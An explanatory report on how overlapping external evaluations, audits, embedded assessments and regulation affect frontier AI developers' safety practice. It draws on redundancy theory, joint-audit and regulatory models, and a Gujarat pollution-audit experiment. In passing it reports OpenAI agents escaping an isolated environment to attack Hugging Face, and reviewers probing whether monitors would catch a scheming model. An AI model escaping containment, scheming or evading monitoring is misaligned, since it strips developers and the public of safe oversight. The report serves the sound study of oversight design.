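# How Overlapping External Audits and Regulatory Reviews Affect the Safety Practice of Frontier AI Developers

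## Who reviews frontier AI developers and what overlap means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and for several years they have also let outsiders do some of the testing. As of November 2026, OpenAI has agreed to let nonprofit researchers work inside the company, two government institutes cooperate with it on testing, and California is suing it. It is unclear whether this scrutiny makes a developer safer, or whether several reviewers do more good than one.

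Outside review of frontier AI developers was fairly obscure until July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction) escaped an isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Hundreds of agents eventually joined in, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access". Executives of six companies then signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, on terms that many safety researchers consider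 far short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

All these reviewers look at some part of a developer's safety practice, meaning what the company does to limit harm through testing, safeguards, security, monitoring, release decisions and incident handling. Many developers publish part of this as a safety framework, a policy that states which risks the company tracks and what it will do at each level of risk. METR's *Updates* already listed such policies from eight companies in February 2025.

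### Evaluating, auditing, embedding, regulating

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "assessment" more or less interchangeably. This is unfortunate, because the words cover quite different amounts of access.

Evaluators usually test a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying. Nonprofits and government institutes do most of this work, often on a version of the model that is not yet public, and often in a hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release and got four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent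 evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Funding for evaluations comes from several sources. METR, the best-known evaluator, is funded by donations and has accepted no money from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free access to their models. OpenAI compensates some outside testers with funding or subsidised computing, whatever the result, according to a summary by Stan Ventures, a secondary source that warrants some caution. The developer reads the results first. The public usually gets a few paragraphs in a "system card", the report that accompanies a new model, although some evaluators publish their full results on their own websites.

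An auditor examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper looks beyond the model to avoid what it calls abstraction error, which means testing one component in isolation and treating the result as a verdict on the whole. A model can pass every behavioural test while the company's security is too weak to stop a thief from copying it, or while staff use a riskier version internally. The auditor would therefore also review governance records, the allocation of computing power and training processes, and interview staff. The board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, and everyone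 else would receive a redacted version.

Who would pay for these audits is unsettled. The obvious arrangement is for the audited company to pay, but Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently because this makes the auditor dependent on its client. Their paper largely proposes a system that does not yet exist at full scale, and several of its many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might well carry out such audits. In the closest current practice, which is narrower, METR has repeatedly reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models to check whether the company's reasoning supports its conclusions.

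An embedded assessor works inside the developer for a limited period with agreed access to internal material. Apollo Research is sending six people into OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see saved copies of a model from different points in its training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to some researchers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that funding was still undecided. OpenAI sees the findings before publication and may redact confidential information.

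A regulator has legal power over the developer. Taxpayers fund it, the law determines what it may demand to see, and its conclusions can lead to an order or a court case as well as a report. The British and American government testing institutes work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, so in that role they are evaluators rather than regulators. Some campaigners want a hybrid called an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by government to check developers against a legal standard.

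### The reviewers of late 2026

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, that is, models covertly working against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends).
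- Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with loss of control, investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR.
- Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.
- Faculty, Accenture's AI business, supplies the outside evaluators at Anthropic, while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government.
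- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart.
- The EU AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for the most capable models.
- The US states act through their own laws and attorneys general; California's has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

Some of these reviewers have ties to one another and to AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, and the EU AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks. As NPR noted, METR disclosed in one of its reports that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Such ties are to be expected in a young field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right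 expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Still, two reviews are less valuable when the reviewers trained together, share funders and use the same tests.

### A few dozen organisations

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR is one of the better-funded ones. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Its website lists 25 technical staff, in addition to its leadership, operations and policy teams.

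The best figures for the companies' own staff are rough. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together have more than 11,000 employees, of whom it could identify 373 working full time on safety. Glass.ai based the count on LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Three of the companies said the safety figure was too low but declined to provide another. If the total is about right, there is one METR researcher for roughly every 440 employees at the four companies. METR's staff also divide their time among companies, and their 2026 risk assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

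So is the shortage one of money or of people? It seems to depend on the organisation. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised, as Business Standard reported. Smaller groups have the more ordinary problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Grants that would vanish in a developer's accounts matter a lot to them: Founders Pledge, an organisation that directs donations, lists $500,000 for the nonprofit FAR.AI and $200,000 for Apart Research, partly because it thinks the EU AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own mandate. (Founders Pledge is raising money for the groups that would fill the gap, so it has a reason to stress it.)

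Because external reviewers are scarce, overlapping reviews of one developer may leave another with no review at all. For example, if METR and Apollo both spend the autumn at OpenAI, neither may have time for a company that no one has reviewed yet.

### Duplicate and complementary overlap

Overlap is duplicative when two or more reviewers examine the same question about the same developer, and complementary when they examine different questions about that developer in the same period.

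OpenAI's November programme contains both complementary and duplicate overlap, going by the division of labour described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training, while Goodfire analyses models during training runs to help find and fix unwanted behaviour. Their work is complementary because they address different questions, so if Transluce misses a badly designed test, there is no reason to expect Goodfire to catch it. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was working against the company, and METR is assessing OpenAI's monitoring. Both reviews bear on whether OpenAI would notice such a model, so they at least partly duplicate each other.

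The work of all four assessors looks like duplication if the question is whether OpenAI's models are aligned, but almost none of it does if the question is about particular tests on particular models. It helps to choose a claim narrow enough to be false. For example, one claim Apollo will examine is that if a model were reasoning about subverting its developer, someone could detect the reasoning.

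A list of reviewers also doesn't show which sort of overlap a company has. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety work, asked OpenAI which outside groups had tested its models. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). If each of these five reviewers examined a different risk, each risk would have had only one outside review.

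Duplicate reviews also differ in how much they add. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large developers, separates confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests, from robustness, in which they apply their own methods. Re-running a test can expose a coding error, a biased scoring rule or a result that changes with small variations in wording, but it cannot show that the test measures the wrong thing. The Forum's example is the "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking puzzle that may reveal skill at puzzles more than skill at real attacks. Ten evaluators could run the same exercise, get the same result and all misjudge the model's skill at real attacks. This is a common blind spot, a fault that no reviewer can find because all of them share the same limits of access, method or scope. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* makes the related point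 that overlapping audits should catch more risks, and that the less correlated their methods are, the better.

Reviewing an auditor's work counts as neither kind of overlap, because the developer is not examined a second time. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the accountants of listed companies. Its staff would check whether an AI auditor did the job properly, and could withdraw the auditor's accreditation if not. Transluce is not acting as an auditor of auditors in its work at OpenAI, because it is reviewing the developer's own tests.

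### From a review to less harm

Reviews are easy to count but the harms they avoid are nearly impossible to count, so it helps to list the steps that link them: review, finding, fix, verified fix, less harm. A finding is one recorded statement by a reviewer that a fault, risk or breach exists, or that a company's claim holds. A fix is a change in safety practice that the developer makes in response. A fix is verified when someone, preferably not the people who made it, tests it and it works. Less harm means fewer bad things happen to anyone as a result.

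FAR.AI's work on Google's Gemini shows how far one can usually trace the effects of an external review. FAR.AI tested whether Gemini would try to talk users into terrible views, and found that it would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when a user made it directly. According to Founders Pledge, after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

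This case includes a review, a finding and a fix with a measured result, which is more than most cases offer. Whether the fix counts as verified depends on who measured it. If the figure comes from Google's own tests, a repeat by FAR.AI would be stronger evidence. Google made the change after the disclosure but might have made it anyway. Showing that harm fell would also require knowing how many people Gemini had persuaded to endorse massacres before the fix, and that number may be zero.

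A review can fail to improve safety at any step. A developer can ignore an unwelcome finding from a nonprofit, which is why Apollo Research argues that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. Verification also takes time. Ideally, a model would be tested, fixed and tested again before release, but that seems hard to fit into SecureBio's four business days. The last step may be the hardest to get right. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test.

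Two effects do not fit the chain neatly. A developer that expects an inspection may take more care beforehand, which improves safety even without any findings. Apollo suggests that the mere existence of auditors might help slightly in this way. But a reviewer who looks in the wrong place and reports no problem can give a company the confidence to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

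## What theory predicts when several reviewers watch one firm

Much of the case for checking the same thing twice comes from the study of government. Martin Landau's 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* opens with an airliner that had a faulty rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane, and Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because each is "a very redundant system". He also argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts. This was his objection to cutting duplication to save money, which managers often do.

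Landau also thought of every plan as an experiment, which teaches little without a control. A review likewise teaches little without another to compare it with. If one evaluator clears a model, outsiders learn that evaluator's opinion, but if a second examines the same question and disagrees, they also learn that at least one of the two is wrong.

### The detection formula

Let p be the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer finds a fault that is present. The reviewer misses it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

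1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The blog Farnam Street quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems*. If each brake circuit in a car fails one time in 10, two independent circuits fail together one time in 100, and three fail together one time in 1,000.

Reviewers are probably much less reliable than brakes. Suppose each one finds half of all faults, including half of those the others missed. Two reviewers then find 75% of the faults, three find 87.5% and four find about 94%, so each new reviewer adds half as much as the one before.

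This is a good return if the reviewers miss faults independently of one another, work as hard together as they would alone, and never object to something harmless, and if the public hears what they found. Doran explains in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that legal scholars who defend overlapping government programmes rely on the programmes' risks of failure being independent, while critics point to waste and the burden of coordination. Doran thinks the overlap in American federal programmes is mostly an accidental result of congressional committees protecting their jurisdictions. The overlap around AI developers also looks fairly accidental, since nobody chose California's attorney general, the EU AI Office and four embedded assessors so that their mistakes would be independent.

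### Faults that nobody can reach

Suppose that 30% of a developer's faults are a common blind spot, perhaps because they sit in an internal project that no access agreement covers. Each reviewer still finds 50% of all faults, so each must be finding about 71% of the reachable ones (0.5 ÷ 0.7). Three reviewers together find nearly all the reachable faults, but this is only 68% of the total:

0.7 × (1 − 0.286³) ≈ 0.68

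A thousand reviewers could not get past 70%.

A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add about one percentage point to the total detection rate. A specialist who has access to the excluded project and finds half of the faults there, but none anywhere else, would raise the total from 68% to 83%, despite an individual detection rate of only 15%. Individual detection rates would therefore be a poor guide to which evaluator to add.

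*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the DC-10 airliner as the classic engineering example of this problem. Its redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed all of them.

Differences in how hard faults are to find have a similar effect. If half of the faults are easy, so that each reviewer finds 90% of them, and half are hard, so that each finds 10%, each reviewer still finds 50% on average. Three reviewers then find 99.9% of the easy faults and 27% of the hard ones, or 63.5% overall, because they mostly find the same easy faults.

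The developer can make this worse without meaning to. Apollo Research, itself an auditor, lists "overfitting to audits" among the limits of auditing. A developer that knows which tests are coming may fix only the problems those tests measure, and reviewers who use the same tests will then increasingly miss the same problems.

### When reviewers rely on one another

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. One reason is what he called social shirking. Guards, unlike backup hydraulic pumps, are aware of each other, and they may take less care if they think someone else will deal with the problem.

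Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, connects this to the psychology of bystanders. People feel less responsible when others are present. They also look to one another to judge whether something is wrong, and if nobody looks worried, they conclude that all is well. Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. He suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice, though nobody tried a smaller review.

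In the formula, shirking lowers p, the share of faults each reviewer finds, as the number of reviewers n rises. If each of three reviewers relies on the others and finds only 20% of faults, together they find 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, while one diligent reviewer finds 50%. But three reviewers do worse than one only if shirking causes a large drop in each reviewer's share, from 50% to below about 21%.

Sagan's own illustration was more pessimistic. As *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes it, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The detection formula then gives 84% for two guards, 83% for three, 76% for four, 56% for five and 0% for six.

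Bunn replied that the collapse depends on the subtraction. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the total peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think a sixth guard ruins security. He also pointed out that no public data showed the true shape of the curve, and the same seems to be true for AI reviewers today.

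He thought that adding people could even make each individual more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. A larger force might stay and fight. Something similar could apply to evaluators. A small nonprofit that depends on a developer's goodwill for access may be tempted to soften an unwelcome finding, but a developer would find it awkward to shut out three groups that had all reached the same conclusion.

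Bunn's remedy was to collect data from mock attacks designed by people independent of the guard force. The equivalent for AI would be to plant known faults and test whether reviewers find fewer of them when they know that others are looking. He also objected to discussing effectiveness without specifying the threat. Nuclear regulators define a "design basis threat", the number and capabilities of the attackers that a site must defeat. A claim that three reviewers would detect a scheming model needs a similar specification, because a review that catches a clumsy schemer may have little chance of catching a careful one.

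Besides shirking, another of the three dangers Sagan listed is that an added component can bring down the whole system, as when an aircraft engine catches fire. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers. Each reviewer with deep access to a developer likewise adds a route by which secrets could leak. If each has a 1% chance of causing a serious leak, four reviewers have a combined chance of almost 4%. This danger is smaller for an evaluator who only questions a finished model than for one who can read source code.

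Sagan's remaining danger was overcompensation, which means taking more risks because the system seems safer. If each reviewer independently catches half of all faults, one reviewer lets through 50% and three let through 12.5%, so a developer would have to create four times as many faults to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely, but perhaps not absurd if a company releases much riskier models because of the extra review.

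Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three dangers in a simplified security system. With insider infiltration, security rose and then fell before reaching the desired level, because the number of guards grew while the system's capacity to control them stayed fixed. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the infiltration problem. Overcompensation alone did not cause a reversal, but it made the system easier for infiltrators to upset. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms can work as he described, but not that they do so in practice.

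### Joint audits

Reviewers may also cut their effort deliberately. In a joint audit, two accounting firms separately audit a company and sign a common report. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, developed the first theoretical model of such audits, which challenged the usual argument that two auditors are better than one. In the model, each firm pays for its own work but benefits from the other's, so each has a reason to do less.

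Deng and colleagues distinguish big audit firms from small ones in two respects. A big firm can improve the precision of its evidence more cheaply, and it bears a larger share of the cost if the accounts turn out to be wrong, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. They then compare three arrangements:

- One big firm audits alone. This is the benchmark.
- Two big firms audit jointly. Their combined evidence is exactly as precise as the lone firm's, and the fees are lower.
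- A big firm and a small firm audit jointly. Their combined evidence is less precise than the lone firm's. The fees are also lower if the two firms have similar technology and the big one bears most of the cost of mistakes.

So in this model the extra auditor adds nothing at best. Fees are also lower only because the model leaves out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could easily cancel out the saving. The European Commission was considering this pairing of a big and a small auditor at the time, partly to help smaller auditors grow. The same concern probably applies to building up the field of AI evaluation by pairing new groups with established ones.

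There is an important difference, though. Joint auditors sign one report, while most reviewers of frontier AI developers produce their own. If Apollo publishes a fault that METR missed in the same system, this is embarrassing for METR, and the prospect of embarrassment should keep METR careful. Sharing a report removes much of that incentive. (How real joint audits have turned out is a separate question, and the findings are mixed.)

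Political scientists made a similar correction to Landau's theory. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, noted that earlier work had taken the behaviour of government agencies as given. In his model, a politician decides how many agencies should handle a task, but the agencies choose their own policies or effort and may not share the politician's goals.

### Publishing the best of three

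A company that commissions three assessments and publishes the most favourable one will look better than it is, even if every assessor is honest. This is the simplest form of reviewer shopping. Let each assessment equal the truth plus a random error, with the errors independent, normally distributed and equally large on average. The highest of three such draws lies, on average, 3/(2√π) standard deviations above the truth, which is about 0.85. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely results scatter.)

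For example, suppose a developer deserves a safety score of 60 out of 100, and honest assessments vary around that score with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of two assessments averages 65.6, the highest of three averages 68.5 and the highest of five averages 71.6.

The average of the same three assessments would be a better guide than any one of them, because it would centre on 60 with a standard deviation of just under 6. Whether the extra reviewers inform or mislead the public therefore depends on who chooses what to publish. A public register that listed every review before it started would remove much of the company's advantage from choosing which assessment to publish, because a reader who knew that the company had commissioned three could subtract 8.5 points from the published score.

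A company can also choose a favorable measure instead of a favorable reviewer. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a regulated company that reports a figure to an auditor over twelve rounds. In one version, called Cherry-pick, the company draws five noisy estimates each round and reports the highest. This represents choosing among several defensible definitions, such as which users to count.

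Burnat and Davidson also distinguish two ways a false report can escape detection. The company can limit its exaggeration to rounds that nobody audits, or it can base its report on so little data that the auditor cannot tell exaggeration from noise. Using its basic rule with no further tolerance, their auditor flags a reported rate of 50% based on 1,000 cases if it is more than about 3 percentage points from the truth. With 100 cases the margin is nearly 10 points, so an exaggeration of 5 points goes undetected.

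Keeping a random audit schedule secret stops a company from being honest only on audit days, and requiring a minimum sample size addresses the problem of too little data. A second reviewer who arrives on the same announced date and looks at the same small sample solves neither problem. Burnat and Davidson's experiments are synthetic, and the two make no claim about how often real companies behave like this.

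### Two regulators and one company

Shopping for a reviewer is harder when the reviewer is a regulator, because a company usually cannot choose its regulator without moving, but it can try to win the regulator over. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the company it is supposed to control.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that splitting up the regulator can protect against collusion with the firm. They assume that regulators are "nonbenevolent", meaning self-interested. If the government divides the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators, each has less discretion to misuse, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent.

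As a simplified example, suppose that concealing a security failure is worth $10 million to a developer. If one inspector holds all the evidence, the developer can offer up to $10 million for silence. If two inspectors could each expose the failure, the developer has to bribe both, and the money it pays one is wasted if the other reports the failure. The same logic applies to AI evaluators, though a developer is more likely to offer them future access, contracts or jobs than cash. Adding a second inspector helps much less if both hope for a job at the same company.

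The result has limits. Laffont and Martimort consider regulators who offer the company corrupt deals that it would accept whatever its circumstances, and according to the longer abstract of their paper, the result is robust to other changes only if this holds. Their model also divides the monitoring among regulators, which is closer to complementary overlap than to three reviewers repeating one test.

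Separation also has a drawback. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds that having two regulators instead of one reduces the firm's "informational rent", the profit it makes from knowing things regulators do not. This benefits the public, but having two regulators also reduces allocative efficiency, so the economy gets less value from its resources.

One problem is that regulators may want different things. If one authority fines a developer for every late incident report and another fines it for every inaccurate one, each fine is sensible on its own, but together they make the developer's security team choose between investigating quickly and investigating properly. Either authority can improve its own figures by raising its fine, but this makes the other's figures worse. The developer may well satisfy both by reporting as little as possible.

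Economists call this situation common agency. Several "principals" want something done and try to influence the one "agent" who does it. Bernheim and Whinston proved in *Common Agency* (1986) that principals who act independently induce the resulting action at the lowest total cost, but that the action is efficient only if they could have obtained the ideal action at the ideal cost by acting together. This condition is demanding when the agent's effort is hard to observe, and AI developers have outside reviewers because their effort is hard to observe.

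So uncoordinated regulators may get a developer to do the wrong thing at low cost. *Incentives in Common Agency* considers an agent who divides unobserved effort among several tasks while the principals disagree about the best division. It proposes a contingent monitoring scheme under which the principals would coordinate and the agent would see the tasks as complementary. The scheme works if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as it gets richer, which would be hard to establish for OpenAI. It would be simpler for the regulators to talk to each other before writing their demands.

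### Who gets to block

Reviewers can also object to a model that has nothing wrong with it. If each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of doing so, and they err independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of an objection.

Safety engineers describe such rules as "K-out-of-N" systems. *Probability of failure of the safety function* (Iddir, 2024) defines these as systems that perform their function if at least K of their N parts are working. One-out-of-three means that any reviewer can block a release, two-out-of-three is a majority vote, and three-out-of-three means that all three must agree to block it. The table uses the same reviewers throughout, with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The last column assumes that one model in ten has the fault.

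| Rule for blocking a release | Blocks a faulty model | Blocks a sound model | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Any of three | 87.5% | 27% | 26% |
| Two of three | 50% | 2.8% | 66% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.1% | 93% |

Because each reviewer detects 50% of faulty models, majority voting catches exactly as many as one reviewer does, and most of its benefit is in avoiding false alarms. If each reviewer found 70% of faults, a majority would find 78%, but if each found 30%, a majority would find only 22%. Voting is therefore worse than relying on one reviewer for detecting rare and subtle faults, which most reviewers probably miss.

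Voting also makes little sense when the reviewers examined different things. If a security auditor finds that anyone could steal the model, and two biology evaluators raise no objection because they never looked at security, a majority vote would overrule a correct finding.

Letting any one reviewer block has the highest detection rate in theory, but it may lead each reviewer to work less hard. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes this problem in legislatures where several bodies must approve a law. Each body pays close attention only some of the time, because another may catch the mistake, so occasionally a law passes that none of them examined closely. The outcome can be worse than with a single decision-maker.

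A simple game shows how adding reviewers can make a model less likely to receive even one proper examination. Suppose a careful look takes a reviewer 1 unit of effort and always works, while releasing an unexamined model harms every reviewer by the equivalent of 4 units on average. A lone reviewer always looks. When there are several, each is indifferent between looking and skipping if the chance that nobody else looks is one in four. With two reviewers, each therefore looks 75% of the time, and the chance that nobody looks is one in 16. With three, each looks half the time, and the chance that nobody looks is one in eight. With ten, the chance that nobody looks is more than one in five.

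Vetoes have another problem in a voluntary system, because the developer chooses its reviewers. If any one of them can block a release worth billions, the developer will invite only a few, friendly reviewers.

The alternative is to send all findings to one authority, which checks the evidence and decides. Suppose this authority upholds 90% of cases against faulty models and dismisses 80% of cases against sound ones. With findings from the same three reviewers, it would block 79% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones. This is better than the result of any vote, at least if detection is the priority. An authority can also notice that two regulators have made incompatible demands, or that three reports describe the same fault.

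These numbers depend on how accurately the authority judges findings. If it wrongly dismisses one real fault in ten, detection cannot exceed 90%, however many reviewers there are. The authority is also the obvious target for capture, and Landau's concern about the lack of redundancy applies to it because it has no duplicate. Publishing the findings alongside the decision would at least let others see what the authority rejected.

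### When another reviewer helps

Adding a reviewer improves detection only if the extra scrutiny outweighs any drop in everyone's effort. The more reviewers there are, the smaller the drop needed to cancel the benefit of adding another. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of catching a fault. Adding a second reviewer still helps if both chances fall to 30%, but adding a fourth does harm if all four fall even to 40%. Individual blame therefore matters more as the number of reviewers grows, and each should have a named task and publish under its own name. A new reviewer who can find faults the others can't is less likely to reduce detection, because the reviewers have less work they can leave to one another.

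Whether another reviewer is worth having also depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with holding up a sound model. If any reviewer can block, one model in ten is faulty and the error rates are those in the table, a second reviewer is worthwhile when a missed fault does more than about three times as much harm. The ratio rises to almost six for a third reviewer and over ten for a fourth. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is surely harmful enough to justify the extra review, while one that is sometimes rude to customers is not. Sending the findings to a competent authority lowers the required ratio because the authority throws out many of the false alarms.

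Evaluators are scarce, so a reviewer assigned to one developer is unavailable to another. If each reviewer independently detects 50% of a developer's faults, a third reviewer finds another 12.5% at a developer that already has two, but would find 50% at a developer with no outside review. The third review is the better use of the reviewer's time only if faults at the developer that already has two reviewers do at least four times as much damage.

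## Field experiments on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked

Most of the detection arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer who finds a fault will report it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this assumption on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, also tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the factories they inspect. The evidence is unusually good because the researchers randomly chose which factories got the new system and had the pollution measured independently.

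### The old system in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the old system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

On paper, the system had many safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit could have its water and electricity cut off.

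Nobody involved thought the system worked. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, and a report could be had for as little as 10,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking measurements at all. The regulator considered the reports useless and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits on the grounds that the regulator wasn't following up on them. (It lost.)

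### What the researchers changed

The sample consisted of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and put 233 under new terms, which had four parts:

- Assignment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
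- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. A back-check is a second, independent measurement made to test whether the first reviewer reported truthfully.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the worst quarter got 35,000.

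A back-check is a form of duplicate overlap that costs less than a full second audit. The colleges repeat only some of the readings, but the auditor doesn't know which ones and so has a reason to be careful with all of them.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with measured pollution under both systems.

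### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors' readings for airborne particles put 93% of plants within the legal limit, while back-checks found 59% of them above it. About 73% of the audit readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that were legal but not conspicuously low. Some audits reported much more pollution than the plant produced, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

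The next table covers all the air and water pollutants and is based on Duflo and colleagues' regression estimates. The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming the back-checks are accurate.

| | Old system | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations missing from the audits | 65% | 14% |

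In effect, auditors under the old system reported 35% of violations, and auditors on the new terms reported 86%. If auditors under the old system made independent errors, it would take five of them to report as many violations as one auditor on the new terms (1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%). But their errors would hardly be independent, because the same plant would be paying all five.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants they audited under the new system than at those they audited under the old one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

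About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants audited under the new terms than at the comparison plants. Most of the decrease was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

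The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up in response to honest reports were the dirtiest ones. This makes sense, since those plants were the most likely to be punished. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

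The reform has an estimated cost of about $1,300 per plant and an estimated benefit of $7,300, but Duflo and colleagues call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Which part of the reform worked

Nobody knows the separate effects of auditor assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the plants on new terms got all three together. The sample was too small to test each one separately.

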